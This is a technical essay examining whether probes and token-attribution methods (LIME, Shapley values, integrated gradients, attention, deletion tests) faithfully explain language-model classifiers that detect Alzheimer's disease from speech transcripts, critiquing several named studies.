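By layer 14, Llama has mixed earlier text into a token's hidden state 14 times. The score shown on "stool" is therefore a score for the transcript up to and including that word.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models (2023)* reports a direction in several models that separates positive from negative text. The models represented sentiment at emotional words, but they also summarised it at punctuation marks and names, which have no sentiment of their own. Removing the direction everywhere reduced a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews by 76%. Removing it only at commas caused nearly half of that drop.

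If someone coloured the tokens of those reviews by their sentiment score, some commas would stand out, even though commas are neither positive nor negative. CHAT markers are also punctuation, so a `[//]` that stands out in a patient's transcript doesn't establish that corrections are a sign of Alzheimer's disease, though readers could easily conclude that it does. Corrections may be a sign of the disease, but the model may instead be using `[//]` as a convenient place to summarise the preceding sentence, and the score can't distinguish between these possibilities.

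To classify dementia, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde put each transcript into a template that ends with a statement of the patient's diagnosis, with the diagnosis left blank. In one of their BERT models, the classification layer used only the marker that opens the text, not the blank. A probe could still predict the diagnosis from the blank's hidden state in the last layer, with an F1 (averaged over the two classes) of 0.766, compared with 0.768 for the opening marker. The blank is identical in every transcript, so all of the information at that position came from other tokens. The probe did poorly there in the early layers and best around layers 8 to 10, after the model had mixed in information from the rest of the text.

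One could test how much a word's score depends on its context by keeping the word fixed and changing the text before it. For example, one could place the same `[//]` after the opening sentences of a hundred speakers, both patients and controls, and record its score each time. If the score depends mainly on the speaker, the marker's colour reflects the preceding text more than the marker itself. Jiang and colleagues do not report such a test.

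### Whether the output depends on the direction

The blank in that BERT model also shows why we can't answer this question with a probe. No later computation uses the blank's hidden state in the last layer, so changing it could not change the classifier's output. Yet the probe scored almost as well there as at the position that determines the output.

Something similar may apply to the revised Llama results. The diagnosis comes from the last token, so the layer-15 hidden states of other tokens can affect it only through attention steps in later layers. Programmers often number the 16 layers from 0 to 15. If Jiang and colleagues did so, layer 15 is the last one, and the scores of every token except the last describe hidden states that have no effect on the diagnosis. If they counted from 1, one layer remains, and those hidden states can still affect the diagnosis through it. In both cases,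 a word may also influence the diagnosis through earlier layers, but the layer-15 score doesn't measure that influence.

The probe also learned to predict the clinicians' diagnosis rather than the classifier's answer. For the label-smoothing model, the two differ in about 15% of the test transcripts, most of them from controls. A second probe, trained to predict the model's answers, would be better suited to explaining them. If it scored individual words very differently, the first probe's scores would be a poor guide to the classifier's behaviour.

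To test dependence directly, researchers can remove the direction from the hidden states while the model is running:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

After this step the probe score w·h′ is exactly 0, and everything at right angles to w is unchanged. Researchers can then measure how much the predicted probability of Alzheimer's disease changes and compare this with the effect of removing a random direction. The sentiment study got its 76% from this type of intervention. Llama-3.2-1B is small enough that the experiment would take little extra work, so it is a bit frustrating that the 2026 study didn't include it.

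Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde did intervene on their own models, masking words chosen by token attribution instead of probe scores. Their main model made its prediction at the blank, and a probe there reached an F1 of 0.80, the best of any position they tested in the last layer. With shuffled diagnoses, the F1 fell to 0.47. However, masking the top 5% of words that attribution had linked to dementia lowered the predicted probability of dementia by only 0.008. Masking half of the words raised it by 0.03, although a text with so many gaps may confuse the model for other reasons. The two standard classifiers responded more to masking, even though probes on their hidden states did slightly worse. These results show that a dementia classifier can contain diagnostic information that a probe reads easily, while the highlighted words have little effect on its prediction. They don't refute Jiang and colleagues,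 who used a different model and a different way of scoring words.

### Training without the markers

In the revised study, Jiang and colleagues came closest to an intervention when they removed the CHAT markers from the transcripts and retrained Llama. F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.78 on Pitt and from 0.84 to 0.82 on CCC.

These losses are small for cues that were supposed to be crucial. They also don't show that the original classifier ignored the markers, because the experiment compares two different classifiers. For example, the invented speakers either leave out the overflowing sink and use many fillers, or do neither. A classifier trained on their full transcripts could rely entirely on fillers.

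| Classifier | Transcripts it labels | Cue it uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with fillers | With fillers | Fillers | 100% |
| Trained with fillers | Fillers removed | Fillers, now absent | 50% |
| Trained without fillers | Fillers removed | The missing sink | 100% |

A retraining experiment compares only the top and bottom rows, which show no loss even though the original classifier depended completely on fillers. The middle row would reveal that dependence, and it requires no retraining. The result of Jiang and colleagues therefore shows that a Llama model can reach nearly the same accuracy on these corpora without the markers, but not how much the model with markers used them.

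The markers are probably easy to replace because removing them leaves traces. Take the invented line from earlier:

`the [/] the boy is taking (..) &-uh <the cake> [//] the cookies and the stool +...`

If one deletes everything that matches the ten patterns in the first version's list, the result is

`the the boy is taking the cookies and the stool +...`

The doubled "the" still shows the repetition, and the sign for trailing off remains because no pattern covers it. The pattern for angle brackets also removes the words inside them, so "the cake" is gone. If the revised study used the same patterns, its ablation removed some of the patients' own words and left some of the transcriber's codes, which makes the small drop in F1 harder to interpret.

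An experiment in the first version supports the same conclusion as the ablation. Jiang and colleagues stripped the markers from their training transcripts and trained T5 to put them back. T5 then added markers to stripped test transcripts, and the fine-tuned Llama classified these transcripts with an accuracy of 84.2% and an F1 of 0.907, close to its 85.3% and 0.911 on real transcripts.

They took this as a sign that T5 produces realistic data. The result is also evidence about the pause and "uh" markers, because T5 placed them using only the words, without access to the recordings. If the classifier does about as well with predicted pauses as with real ones, the record of where a given patient hesitated adds little to its accuracy. The missing comparison is the same classifier's accuracy on the stripped transcripts before T5 added anything, which would have been the middle row of the table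 above.

### Whether the change shows what improved

Llama's accuracy rose from 44% to 85% with fine-tuning, and the scores of certain tokens rose as well. The higher token scores might explain the higher accuracy.

But a classifier improves by separating patients from controls better, and a marker's score doesn't help with this if it rises equally in both groups. If the average score went from 0.5 to 0.7 for patients and from 0.3 to 0.5 for controls during fine-tuning, the gap between the groups would still be 0.2, even if every token's score had changed by ten times the display threshold. Jiang and colleagues report that the average rose and that the separation "was maintained", which is fairly close to this pattern. To explain better detection, a marker's score would have to rise more in patients' transcripts than in controls', or the model would have to start using a difference that already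 existed.

The study gives the second possibility too little attention. Patients' tokens already scored higher than controls' in the original Llama, even though it was very bad at the task. So some of the information was probably there before fine-tuning, and the model may have improved largely by learning to turn it into the answers "AD" and "Control". This learning could happen in the last layers and at the last token, and the colours on the words in the middle of the transcript would show almost nothing of it.

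Using one w for both models also makes their scores hard to compare. Jiang and colleagues chose the direction because it worked well in the fine-tuned model. Leask and Al Moubayed found that fine-tuning can rearrange the hidden states without changing what they contain, so the original model may represent the same property of a word along a slightly different direction. The word would then score lower in the original model, and fine-tuning would seem to have added a new emphasis on it.

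The labels for "control" and "Alzheimer's disease" are 1 apart, so the threshold, a score change of 0.02, is one fiftieth of that distance. Fine-tuning shifts nearly every hidden state a little, and we can't tell whether 0.02 is large without knowing how much scores move for unrelated reasons.

Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a second copy of Llama on the same transcripts with the diagnoses shuffled. This copy would see the same words and markers and learn the same answer format, but nothing useful about the disease. They could then train a probe on the real diagnoses for each copy, compute the changes in the same way, and colour only the tokens that changed much more in the model fine-tuned on the real diagnoses. If `[//]` and `&-uh` changed just as much in the shuffled copy, their colour would have come from fine-tuning in general and not from anything the model learned about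 patients.

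## What token attribution shows: each word's share of the output

Token attribution divides the classifier's output for one transcript, such as a probability of 0.9 for Alzheimer's disease, among the tokens of that transcript. A positive attribution means the token pushed the output towards Alzheimer's disease, and a negative one means it pushed the output towards "control".

Unlike a probe, attribution does not use the clinicians' diagnosis. If the classifier labels a healthy person as a patient, a good attribution method shows which words led to the mistake. It also covers every way a word can affect the output, not just through the hidden states of one layer.

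However, there are many ways to divide an output among words, and they can give different results for the same classifier and transcript. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a transcript contains the filler `&-uh` or the correction marker `[//]`, and 0 otherwise. The invented line about the boy and the cookies contains one of each, so the output is 1. An attribution method then has to divide that 1 between the filler and the marker.

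### Leaving out one word at a time

The most obvious method is to remove a token, run the classifier again and record the difference. If f(x) is the output for transcript x, then

attribution of token i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

In the example, removing only the filler or only the marker doesn't change the output, because the other cue is still there. Both therefore get an attribution of 0, as does every other token. No word seems to matter, although the classifier would have output 0 if both cues had been missing.

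If a classifier needs only one filler and the transcript has six, leave-one-out gives each of them a score of 0. This problem is probably common in real speech, since a person who hesitates once usually hesitates again.

The results also depend on whether the output is measured as a probability or as log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of disease). Suppose removing a word lowers the log-odds by 1. If the log-odds started at 5, the probability falls only from 0.993 to 0.982. If they started at 0.5, it falls from 0.62 to 0.38. When the output is measured as a probability, a word can therefore appear unimportant because the classifier was already very confident.

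### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes many words at once. Vimbi, Shaffi and Mahmud (2024), in *Interpreting artificial intelligence models*, a review of Alzheimer's research, describe the procedure. For a transcript, it works like this:

1. Make many copies of the transcript, each with a random selection of words removed. For each copy, write down a list z with a 1 for every word that is still there and a 0 for every word that is gone.
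2. Run the classifier on every copy to get f(z).
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original: π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²).
4. Fit a linear model g(z) = c + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … that minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², usually with a penalty for using too many words.
5. Use wᵢ as the attribution of word i.

The last two steps resemble fitting a ridge probe, but the linear model learns to predict the classifier's output rather than the diagnosis.

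The constant σ determines how much the heavily cut copies count. In the two-cue example there are only four possible copies: the original, two that lack one cue, and one that lacks both. Let D be the number of missing cues, and write q for the weight of a copy that lacks one cue and r for the weight of the copy that lacks both. Leaving out the penalty, the best fit gives each cue

w = (1 + q)r / ((2 + q)r + q)

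| σ | Attribution of each cue |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.49 |

With a small σ, the copy that lacks both cues gets almost no weight. The other three all have an output of 1, so LIME nearly agrees with leave-one-out. With a large σ, all four copies get about equal weight, and LIME gives each cue almost one half. The classifier is the same in every row. Its output doesn't change when one cue is removed but drops to 0 when both are, and no linear model can reproduce that. Someone looking at a coloured transcript usually wouldn't know which σ produced the colours.

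On real transcripts, LIME's attributions also have sampling error. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to choose which words to remove from a 100-word description. LIME tries a few thousand of them at random, so two runs on the same transcript can give somewhat different attributions.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For a transcript, imagine starting with no words and adding them back in a random order. Each time, note how much the output changes when word i arrives. The Shapley value of the word is the average change over all possible orders:

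φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here F is the set of all words in the transcript, and the sum runs over every set S of words that doesn't include i. The term v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the words in F in which exactly the words in S come before i.

In the example, the filler arrives either before the correction marker or after it. If it comes first, the output rises from 0 to 1. If it comes second, the output is already 1 and doesn't change:

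φ(filler) = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

The marker also gets ½. The two values add up to the whole output because Shapley values always add up to the difference between the outputs for the full input and the baseline, here an empty transcript. This property is called efficiency or completeness. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* points out that adding attributions preserves it, while averaging them does not. So if a model splits a long word into three tokens, the word's attribution should be the sum of the three tokens' attributions.

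Leave-one-out gave 0 and 0, and Shapley values give ½ and ½. Both are correct because they measure different things. Leave-one-out shows whether the output would change if one word were missing. A doctor who suspects that the transcriber typed `&-uh` by mistake needs to know this, and here the label would stay the same. Shapley values show how much a word contributes on average across different combinations of the other words. They would suit a doctor who wants to know which parts of the transcript the output came from.

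Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the classifier's output for every possible subset of the words, which is impractical for texts longer than a couple of sentences. Researchers therefore use approximations, mostly from a family of methods called SHAP. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde used Partition SHAP, with up to 500 model evaluations per transcript. Many of these evaluations use fragments that no one would say, so a word's Shapley value depends partly on the classifier's output for nonsensical text.

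### Integrated gradients

Other methods compute gradients inside the network instead of removing words. The gradient of the output with respect to an input number is the rate at which the output changes when that number increases slightly. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, so each token has one gradient per number.

To see what they do in the two-cue example, let a and b be 1 if the filler and the marker are present, and let

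f(a, b) = a + b − ab

This gives the correct output in all four cases and is also defined between them. The gradient with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0 when the marker is present. The plain gradient therefore gives both cues a score of 0, for the same reason leave-one-out does.

Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a baseline input x′ and averaging the gradients along a straight line from there to the actual input x:

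IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

If the baseline has neither cue, then a and b both equal α along the line. The gradient for each cue is 1 − α, which averages ½, so each cue gets ½, as with Shapley values. For a real token, researchers do this calculation for every number in its list and add up the results.

Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed the method, justified it with requirements that any attribution should meet. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* summarises these requirements. If an input and its baseline differ in just one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. A feature that the function doesn't depend on must get an attribution of zero. And two networks that give the same output for every possible input must get the same attributions, even if they work differently inside.

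Choosing a baseline is harder for text than for images. A black image is a fairly natural baseline for a photograph, but there is no obvious neutral transcript. Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues (2025) mention two typical choices in *Explaining care need assessment surveys*: lists of zeros, and padding tokens, which are meaningless symbols that fill up short texts. Neither resembles a transcript of a person describing a picture, and the points along the line don't correspond to any words.

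A different baseline can also change the result. Suppose the baseline is a line from a healthy speaker who said "uh" once and corrected nothing, so that a = 1 and b = 0. The output there is already 1, so there is no difference to divide between the cues, and both get 0. These zeros are again correct, but they answer a different question, which is how much each cue raised this person's output above that healthy speaker's. A comparison with a healthy speaker may be closer to what a doctor wants than a comparison with padding, but the reader has to know which one the researchers made.

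### Attention weights

The attention mechanism seems to offer an explanation for free. At each layer, it updates a token's hidden state using a weighted average of lists of numbers computed from the other tokens:

update for token t = Σ α(t, j) vⱼ

The weights α(t, j) are positive and add up to 1. A researcher can colour each word by its weight at the position that determines the answer.

But the weight measures only how much of vⱼ enters the average, not how vⱼ affects the output. Suppose the classifier computes its output directly from this average, as w·(Σ αⱼvⱼ). Token j then contributes αⱼ(w·vⱼ). If w·vⱼ is 0, the token contributes nothing even with a weight of 0.9, and if w·vⱼ is negative, the token pushes the output towards "control". In the two-cue example, both cues could have w·vⱼ = 1. The output would then be 1 whether the classifier put all of its attention on the filler, all of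 it on the marker or half on each.

Jain and Wallace (2019) raised similar objections in *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores, and that very different weights could often produce nearly the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each input, and so hadn't shown that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that one explanation isn't false just because another exists.

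The reply is reasonable, but it mostly shows that attention can be informative in some models. Researchers would still have to show that it is informative in their own clinical classifier. The original experiments also used networks with a single attention layer, whereas BERT has 12, so it isn't obvious which weights to show. Şerbetci and colleagues add that attention maps don't readily distinguish between the labels. A word with a large weight may have pushed the output towards "Alzheimer's disease" or towards "control".

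### The same attributions for different classifiers

Suppose another classifier outputs 1 only if a transcript contains both cues. Its output for the transcript with both is again 1. Whichever cue is added second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets a Shapley value of ½. A third classifier outputs 1 for every transcript.

| The classifier outputs 1 if there is | Leave-one-out, each cue | Shapley value, each cue |
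|---|---|---|
| A filler or a correction marker | 0 | ½ |
| A filler and a correction marker | 1 | ½ |
| Any transcript at all | 0 | 0 |

Shapley values and integrated gradients with an empty baseline can't distinguish the first two classifiers, although removing the filler flips the label in only one of them. Leave-one-out distinguishes those two but can't distinguish the first from the classifier that ignores the transcript.

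Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Attribution methods that are complete, like Shapley values, and linear can fail to beat random guessing when someone uses them to infer how a model behaves. A method is linear if, whenever one model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, the first model's attributions are the same weighted sum of the other two models' attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. The theorems also assume that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

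Suppose two classifiers use only the length of one pause, and both output 0 for no pause and 0.8 for a 4-second pause. Between those points, classifier A's output rises steadily, while classifier B's reaches 1 at 3 seconds and then falls to 0.8. If the baseline is no pause, every attribution method that satisfies completeness gives the 4-second pause an attribution of 0.8 in both cases. A slightly longer pause would raise A's output and lower B's, but we can't tell from the attribution which classifier we have.

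The theorems show that attributions can mislead, but they don't establish that this happens for every classifier researchers train. If a classifier's output is close to a weighted sum of separate cues, Shapley values and leave-one-out nearly agree, and both describe it well. The theorems also don't cover leave-one-out, which isn't complete. In the two-cue example, its attributions add up to 0 instead of 1.

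Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know about the model, then running it repeatedly to find out. This advice makes sense even without their theorems. To check whether the label would stay the same without the fillers, for example, you can delete all of them and run the model again.

### Disagreement on real data

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) studied how often this matters in practice. They compared popular methods by, for instance, counting how many of the most important features two methods shared and checking whether both gave those features the same sign. The methods often disagreed, and the practitioners they surveyed had no principled way of choosing between them.

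Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde ran a small comparison of this kind on dementia transcripts. They used integrated gradients to find the ten words that pushed their main model most strongly towards dementia and the ten that pushed it most strongly away, then checked these words with Partition SHAP. The two methods gave the same direction for 11 of the 20 words, when about 10 would be expected by chance. The rank correlation between the two sets of attributions was 0.362, where 1 would mean the same order.

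This result looks bad, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because SHAP explained one training run, while the integrated gradients were averaged over five, and some words' attributions varied a lot between runs. The word "cookies" had an average attribution of 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so it may well have pushed the output towards dementia in some runs and away from it in others. Both methods highlighted the same kinds of words, mainly names of things in the picture and conversational words such as "well".

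The word "uh" was much more consistent. It occurred in about 41 of the 48 test transcripts, with an average attribution of −0.08 and a standard deviation of only 0.02. According to integrated gradients, then, this model treated fillers on average as a sign of health. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde note that earlier research had linked fillers to cognitive impairment, and they warn against treating "uh" as evidence against dementia. But anyone who takes a red `&-uh` as a sign of dementia because the model highlighted it should, by the same logic, take the negative average as evidence against dementia.

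Attributions can differ between training runs because the models themselves rely on different evidence. *Signal or noise?* compared attributions for electrocardiogram classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. The models all performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The study relates this to the requirement that equivalent networks should get the same attributions. However, that requirement covers only networks with identical outputs for every input, and two models can be equally accurate while relying on different parts of the signal. Each map may therefore be right about its own model. Even so, the maps would be of little help to someone hoping to learn about the disease, because the explanation would depend on the model's random starting point.

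Şerbetci and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison on care-related text, using 72,680 German applications for long-term care benefits. They trained a BERT-type model to predict the official assessment and explained its predictions with attention, two gradient methods and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer according to the strength of the connections while keeping the total the same.

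When the researchers removed the highest-ranked tokens from each application, LRP proved by far the best at finding the tokens the model depended on, and integrated gradients was a distant second. They then combined the attributions into lists of important phrases for each area of daily life, and one of them judged the top 20 phrases in each list by hand. With the better way of combining attributions, 87% of the phrases from integrated gradients and 86% of those from LRP belonged to the correct area. A method can therefore be clearly worse at finding the words a model depends on and still produce a list that looks just as sensible to an expert.

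### Correct attributions for a feature unrelated to the disease

Even a perfect account of the classifier can mislead a reader about the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews work on suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the diagnosis but help a model use other features. Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and LRP all assign importance to these variables.

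For example, suppose that people differ in how often they say "uh" for reasons unrelated to their health. In small talk before the test, patients and controls both average 4 fillers per minute. While describing the picture, controls stay at 4 on average but patients rise to 6. A sensible classifier would subtract one rate from the other:

output = fillers while describing − fillers in small talk

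If half the speakers are patients, the average output is 6/2 + 4/2 − 4 = 1. Now take a person with 5 fillers per minute in the description and 2 in small talk, whose output is 3. For a linear model such as this one, Shapley values measured against the average speaker are easy to compute. Each feature gets its weight times its distance from the average:

description: 1 × (5 − 5) = 0
small talk: −1 × (2 − 4) = +2

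Token attribution assigns all of the output's excess over the average speaker's to the small talk, where this person was unusually fluent. This is correct, because the classifier needs the small talk to interpret the fillers in the description. But a doctor could easily conclude that fluent small talk is a sign of Alzheimer's disease, although the two are not associated in these data.

Attributions can also accurately describe a classifier that learned the wrong task. *MEMOR-E* (2026), a project on assistive robots for people with Alzheimer's disease, applied integrated gradients to a separate classifier for each speaking task in the Pitt corpus. The real controls did only the Cookie Theft task, so the project used synthetic control transcripts for the other tasks. A classifier trained on such data can do well by telling real transcripts from synthetic ones, and integrated gradients would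 then highlight the words it uses to tell them apart.

### How dementia researchers use these methods

Ilias and Askounis (2022) published one of the better-known applications to transcripts. *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods for speech-based cognitive decline* (Shankar, Goh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ilias and Askounis trained several BERT-type models on the ADReSS descriptions, reached an accuracy of 87.5%, and explained the predictions with LIME using 5,000 samples. For a 100-word description, that is about 50 samples for each weight in LIME's linear model, which should keep the sampling error moderate but would not correct for a poorly chosen σ.

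Shankar and colleagues searched six databases and found only 13 studies, published between 2021 and 2025, that explained a model for detecting cognitive decline from speech. Seven used SHAP, three used attention and two used LIME. Eight studies used conventional classifiers, which work with measured features such as vocabulary diversity or pause length instead of transcript tokens, so a SHAP value often measured the contribution of a feature of the whole recording rather than of a particular word. This makes the results easier to interpret, but we can't learn much from them about highlighted words.

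Few of these studies tested their explanations. Five did some formal technical evaluation, three measured whether the important features stayed the same when they trained on different parts of the data, and one measured faithfulness. The three stability checks gave correlations between 0.65 and 0.82, which is respectable but low enough for individual patients' explanations to change. The review also reports that LIME gave inconsistent explanations for similar patients.

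Shankar and colleagues are nevertheless somewhat encouraged that different studies and methods kept identifying the same signs, including longer pauses, slower speech and a smaller vocabulary. These may well be real signs of the disease. But six of the 13 studies used the ADReSS recordings or their successor, most of them with the same 156 people, so the agreement partly reflects a shared dataset. If the patients in it paused more for a reason unrelated to the disease, SHAP, LIME and attention could all still identify pauses as a sign of it.

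Deep-learning models that analyze the sound of the voice have been explained in much the same way. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 such studies across many conditions, excluding those that used only transcripts. Six checked their explanations on external data, and one compared them with labels people had added to the recordings. Ten relied on a narrative comparison with the medical literature, and twelve included neither such a comparison nor any quantitative check.

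*Revealing the Roles of Part-of-Speech Taggers in Alzheimer Disease Detection* computed how important each part of speech was to a classifier and treated agreement with earlier findings as a reason to trust the model's other results. Such agreement is some evidence, since a model that contradicted everything known about the disease would be suspicious. But an attribution method that describes the model badly can still produce a plausible list, as the German comparison suggests. Researchers who accept the familiar results and dismiss the strange ones as noise will also miss the cases in which the classifier really does rely on something strange.

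## Testing whether the highlighted words change the output

An explanation can convince a reader without describing the classifier correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) and faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output). They advise against using human judgement to measure faithfulness, because people who knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation. Neurologists who approve of the highlighted words can confirm that the words look like signs of dementia, but not that the classifier used them.

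An explanation that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the output.

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will ever be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and kind of input. For a dementia classifier, one can measure this by changing the highlighted words and seeing how much the output changes.

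### Deleting words and keeping words

The most common tests remove words in the order of their attributions. If f(x) is the classifier's output for transcript x, then

comprehensiveness at k = f(x) − f(x without the k highest-ranked words)

sufficiency at k = f(x) − f(only the k highest-ranked words)

Researchers usually average each over many values of k. A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness, because the output falls as soon as the top words disappear. It should have low sufficiency, because the top words alone nearly reproduce the output. (The name is confusing, since a low score means that the words suffice.)

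*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives small examples that carry over easily to transcripts. Suppose a classifier adds 0.4 to its output for "uh", 0.3 for "thing", 0.2 for "well" and 0.1 for "stool". For a transcript containing all four words, the output is 1 and the correct attributions are the four weights. The table shows how far the output falls as words are removed.

| Order of removal | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | Average |
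|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 (comprehensiveness) |
| Lowest-ranked first | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 (sufficiency) |

A ranking in exactly the wrong order would swap the two averages, and random rankings would average 0.625 on both. If a method clearly beats random rankings, it has found words whose removal changes this classifier's output. A poor result is harder to interpret, because the ranking may be wrong or the classifier may respond to deletions in complicated ways.

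A perfect ranking can get a mediocre score. If the four weights were 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the correct ranking would have a comprehensiveness of 0.90 instead of 0.75, only because this classifier relies mostly on one word. Redundant cues also lower the score. If a classifier adds 0.7 when either of two words is present and 0.3 when either of two others is, the best possible comprehensiveness is 0.60, because removing only one word of a pair doesn't change the output, as in the earlier example with a filler and a correction marker.

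Edin and colleagues therefore propose normalising the score:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Both limits are calculated for the same classifier and transcript, across all the orders in which the words can be removed. A raw comprehensiveness of 0.60 becomes 1 for the classifier with redundant pairs, but only 0.45 for the one that relies mostly on a single word. The words of a 20-word text can be removed in more than 10¹⁸ orders, so Edin and colleagues approximate the limits with a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step. With BERT, this took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and ten minutes for one of 512.

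Normalising was tested on twelve classifiers of reviews, news articles and sentence pairs. On the same short reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect for the first and quite poor for the second. Normalising often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but rarely changed which attribution method did best within one model. Researchers who only want to compare methods on their own classifier can probably skip it.

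The problem does affect comparisons between dementia classifiers. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde compared three using raw changes in probability. They masked the highlighted words, and also ran the test in reverse, starting with those words masked and then restoring them. Restoring the top half raised the predicted probability of dementia by 0.12 in both standard classifiers but lowered it by 0.09 in their main model. A smaller increase could have meant that the main model relied on more words, each with a smaller effect. A decrease is harder to explain, because these words were supposed to favour dementia.

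The result could still come from a well-known weakness of deletion tests. A transcript with half its words missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's output may change because of the gaps rather than the loss of those particular words. Edin and colleagues replace words with a mask token where the model has one, which helps somewhat because BERT's original training included masks. Deleting the same number of random words from another copy of the transcript also helps, because both versions then have equally many gaps. A larger change from deleting the highlighted words is then evidence that those words matter. The random words should be of similar kinds to the highlighted ones, since losing ten nouns damages a description more than losing ten articles.

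Edin and colleagues also mention the objection that a deletion test is itself an attribution method, so a high score may only mean that two methods agree. Leave-one-out, for example, has an advantage in a test that removes words. I don't think this objection rules out using deletion tests to measure what happens when words disappear, but it makes their scores a weak basis for broader claims about how the model works.

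### Random weights and retraining

Some explanations highlight nearly the same words whatever the classifier has learned. To detect this, researchers replace the trained weights with random numbers and compute the explanation again. If `[//]` is still bright red, its colour came from the text or the network's design rather than from anything the model learned about patients. Failing this check is a serious flaw, but passing it is little evidence that an explanation is accurate, because an explanation can depend on the weights and still describe the model badly.

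Retraining addresses the problem of unfamiliar gaps because a new classifier can adapt to gaps during training. Researchers remove the highlighted words from every transcript and train one classifier on what is left, then train another after removing the same number of random words instead. If the first classifier is much less accurate than the second, the highlighted words contained diagnostic information that the rest of the text couldn't replace, and the original classifier probably used some of it.

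If accuracy hardly changes, we learn almost nothing about the original classifier, because the new one may have switched to another cue. Llama may have done this when Jiang and colleagues retrained it without CHAT markers.

### Edits that leave a natural transcript

A better test changes one thing and keeps the transcript natural. For example, one can replace "he's on the stool" with "he's on the thing" and run the same classifier on both versions. A person might say either, and they are about the same length. Repeating this across many transcripts, replacing specific nouns with vague ones and vague nouns with specific ones, shows whether the output depends on vague nouns in general or only in a few odd sentences.

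If the output changes consistently, the classifier depends on the edited cue in transcripts like these. If it doesn't, the cue may be irrelevant, or other cues may make it redundant. Researchers can check for redundancy by editing several related cues at once, such as all the vague nouns and all the fillers. They also need neutral edits for comparison, because a classifier that reacts to any change of wording would seem to depend on every cue they edit.

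Novikova (2021), in *Robustness and Sensitivity of BERT Models Predicting Alzheimer’s Disease from Text*, is the clearest example of this approach on Alzheimer's transcripts, although some of its edits are far from natural. Novikova fine-tuned BERT on the ADReSS training transcripts and altered only the 48 test transcripts, so every result concerns the same classifier. There were five kinds of alteration:

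- deleting all filled pauses ("um" and "uh");
- deleting information units, the standard items that people mention in the picture, either all at once or by category (subjects, locations, objects and actions);
- replacing between 10% and 90% of words with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database;
- replacing the same shares with words that an older language model, word2vec, treats as similar;
- translating the transcript into German and back.

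A classifier that relies on clinically meaningful cues should perform worse when fillers or information units are deleted. The other changes roughly preserve the meaning, so they should have little effect on a robust classifier. The numbers of people in this table are calculated from the reported sensitivities and specificities, with 24 patients and 24 controls.

| Test transcripts | Accuracy | Patients labelled AD | Controls labelled AD |
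|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83% | 19 | 3 |
| Fillers deleted | 83% | 19 | 3 |
| All information units deleted | 81% | 23 | 8 |
| Actions deleted | 77% | 22 | 9 |
| Locations deleted | 77% | 20 | 7 |
| Objects deleted | 75% | 22 | 10 |
| Subjects deleted | 79% | 19 | 5 |
| 10% replaced with similar words | 83% | 21 | 5 |
| 10% replaced with synonyms | 77% | 21 | 8 |
| Translated into German and back | 75% | 18 | 6 |

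Deleting the fillers changed none of the measures. Deleting information units lowered accuracy by two to eight percentage points, but none of the drops was statistically significant. Novikova concluded that BERT is not sensitive enough to the removal of clinically important information. She also found that BERT misclassified healthy women more often than healthy men. Under synonym replacement, the error rate for healthy women was 14% higher on average.

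If someone highlighted `uh` in these transcripts and claimed that it drove the diagnoses, the result for fillers would be strong evidence against that claim. But Novikova reports only measures based on the labels, so the probabilities may have changed without crossing the threshold.

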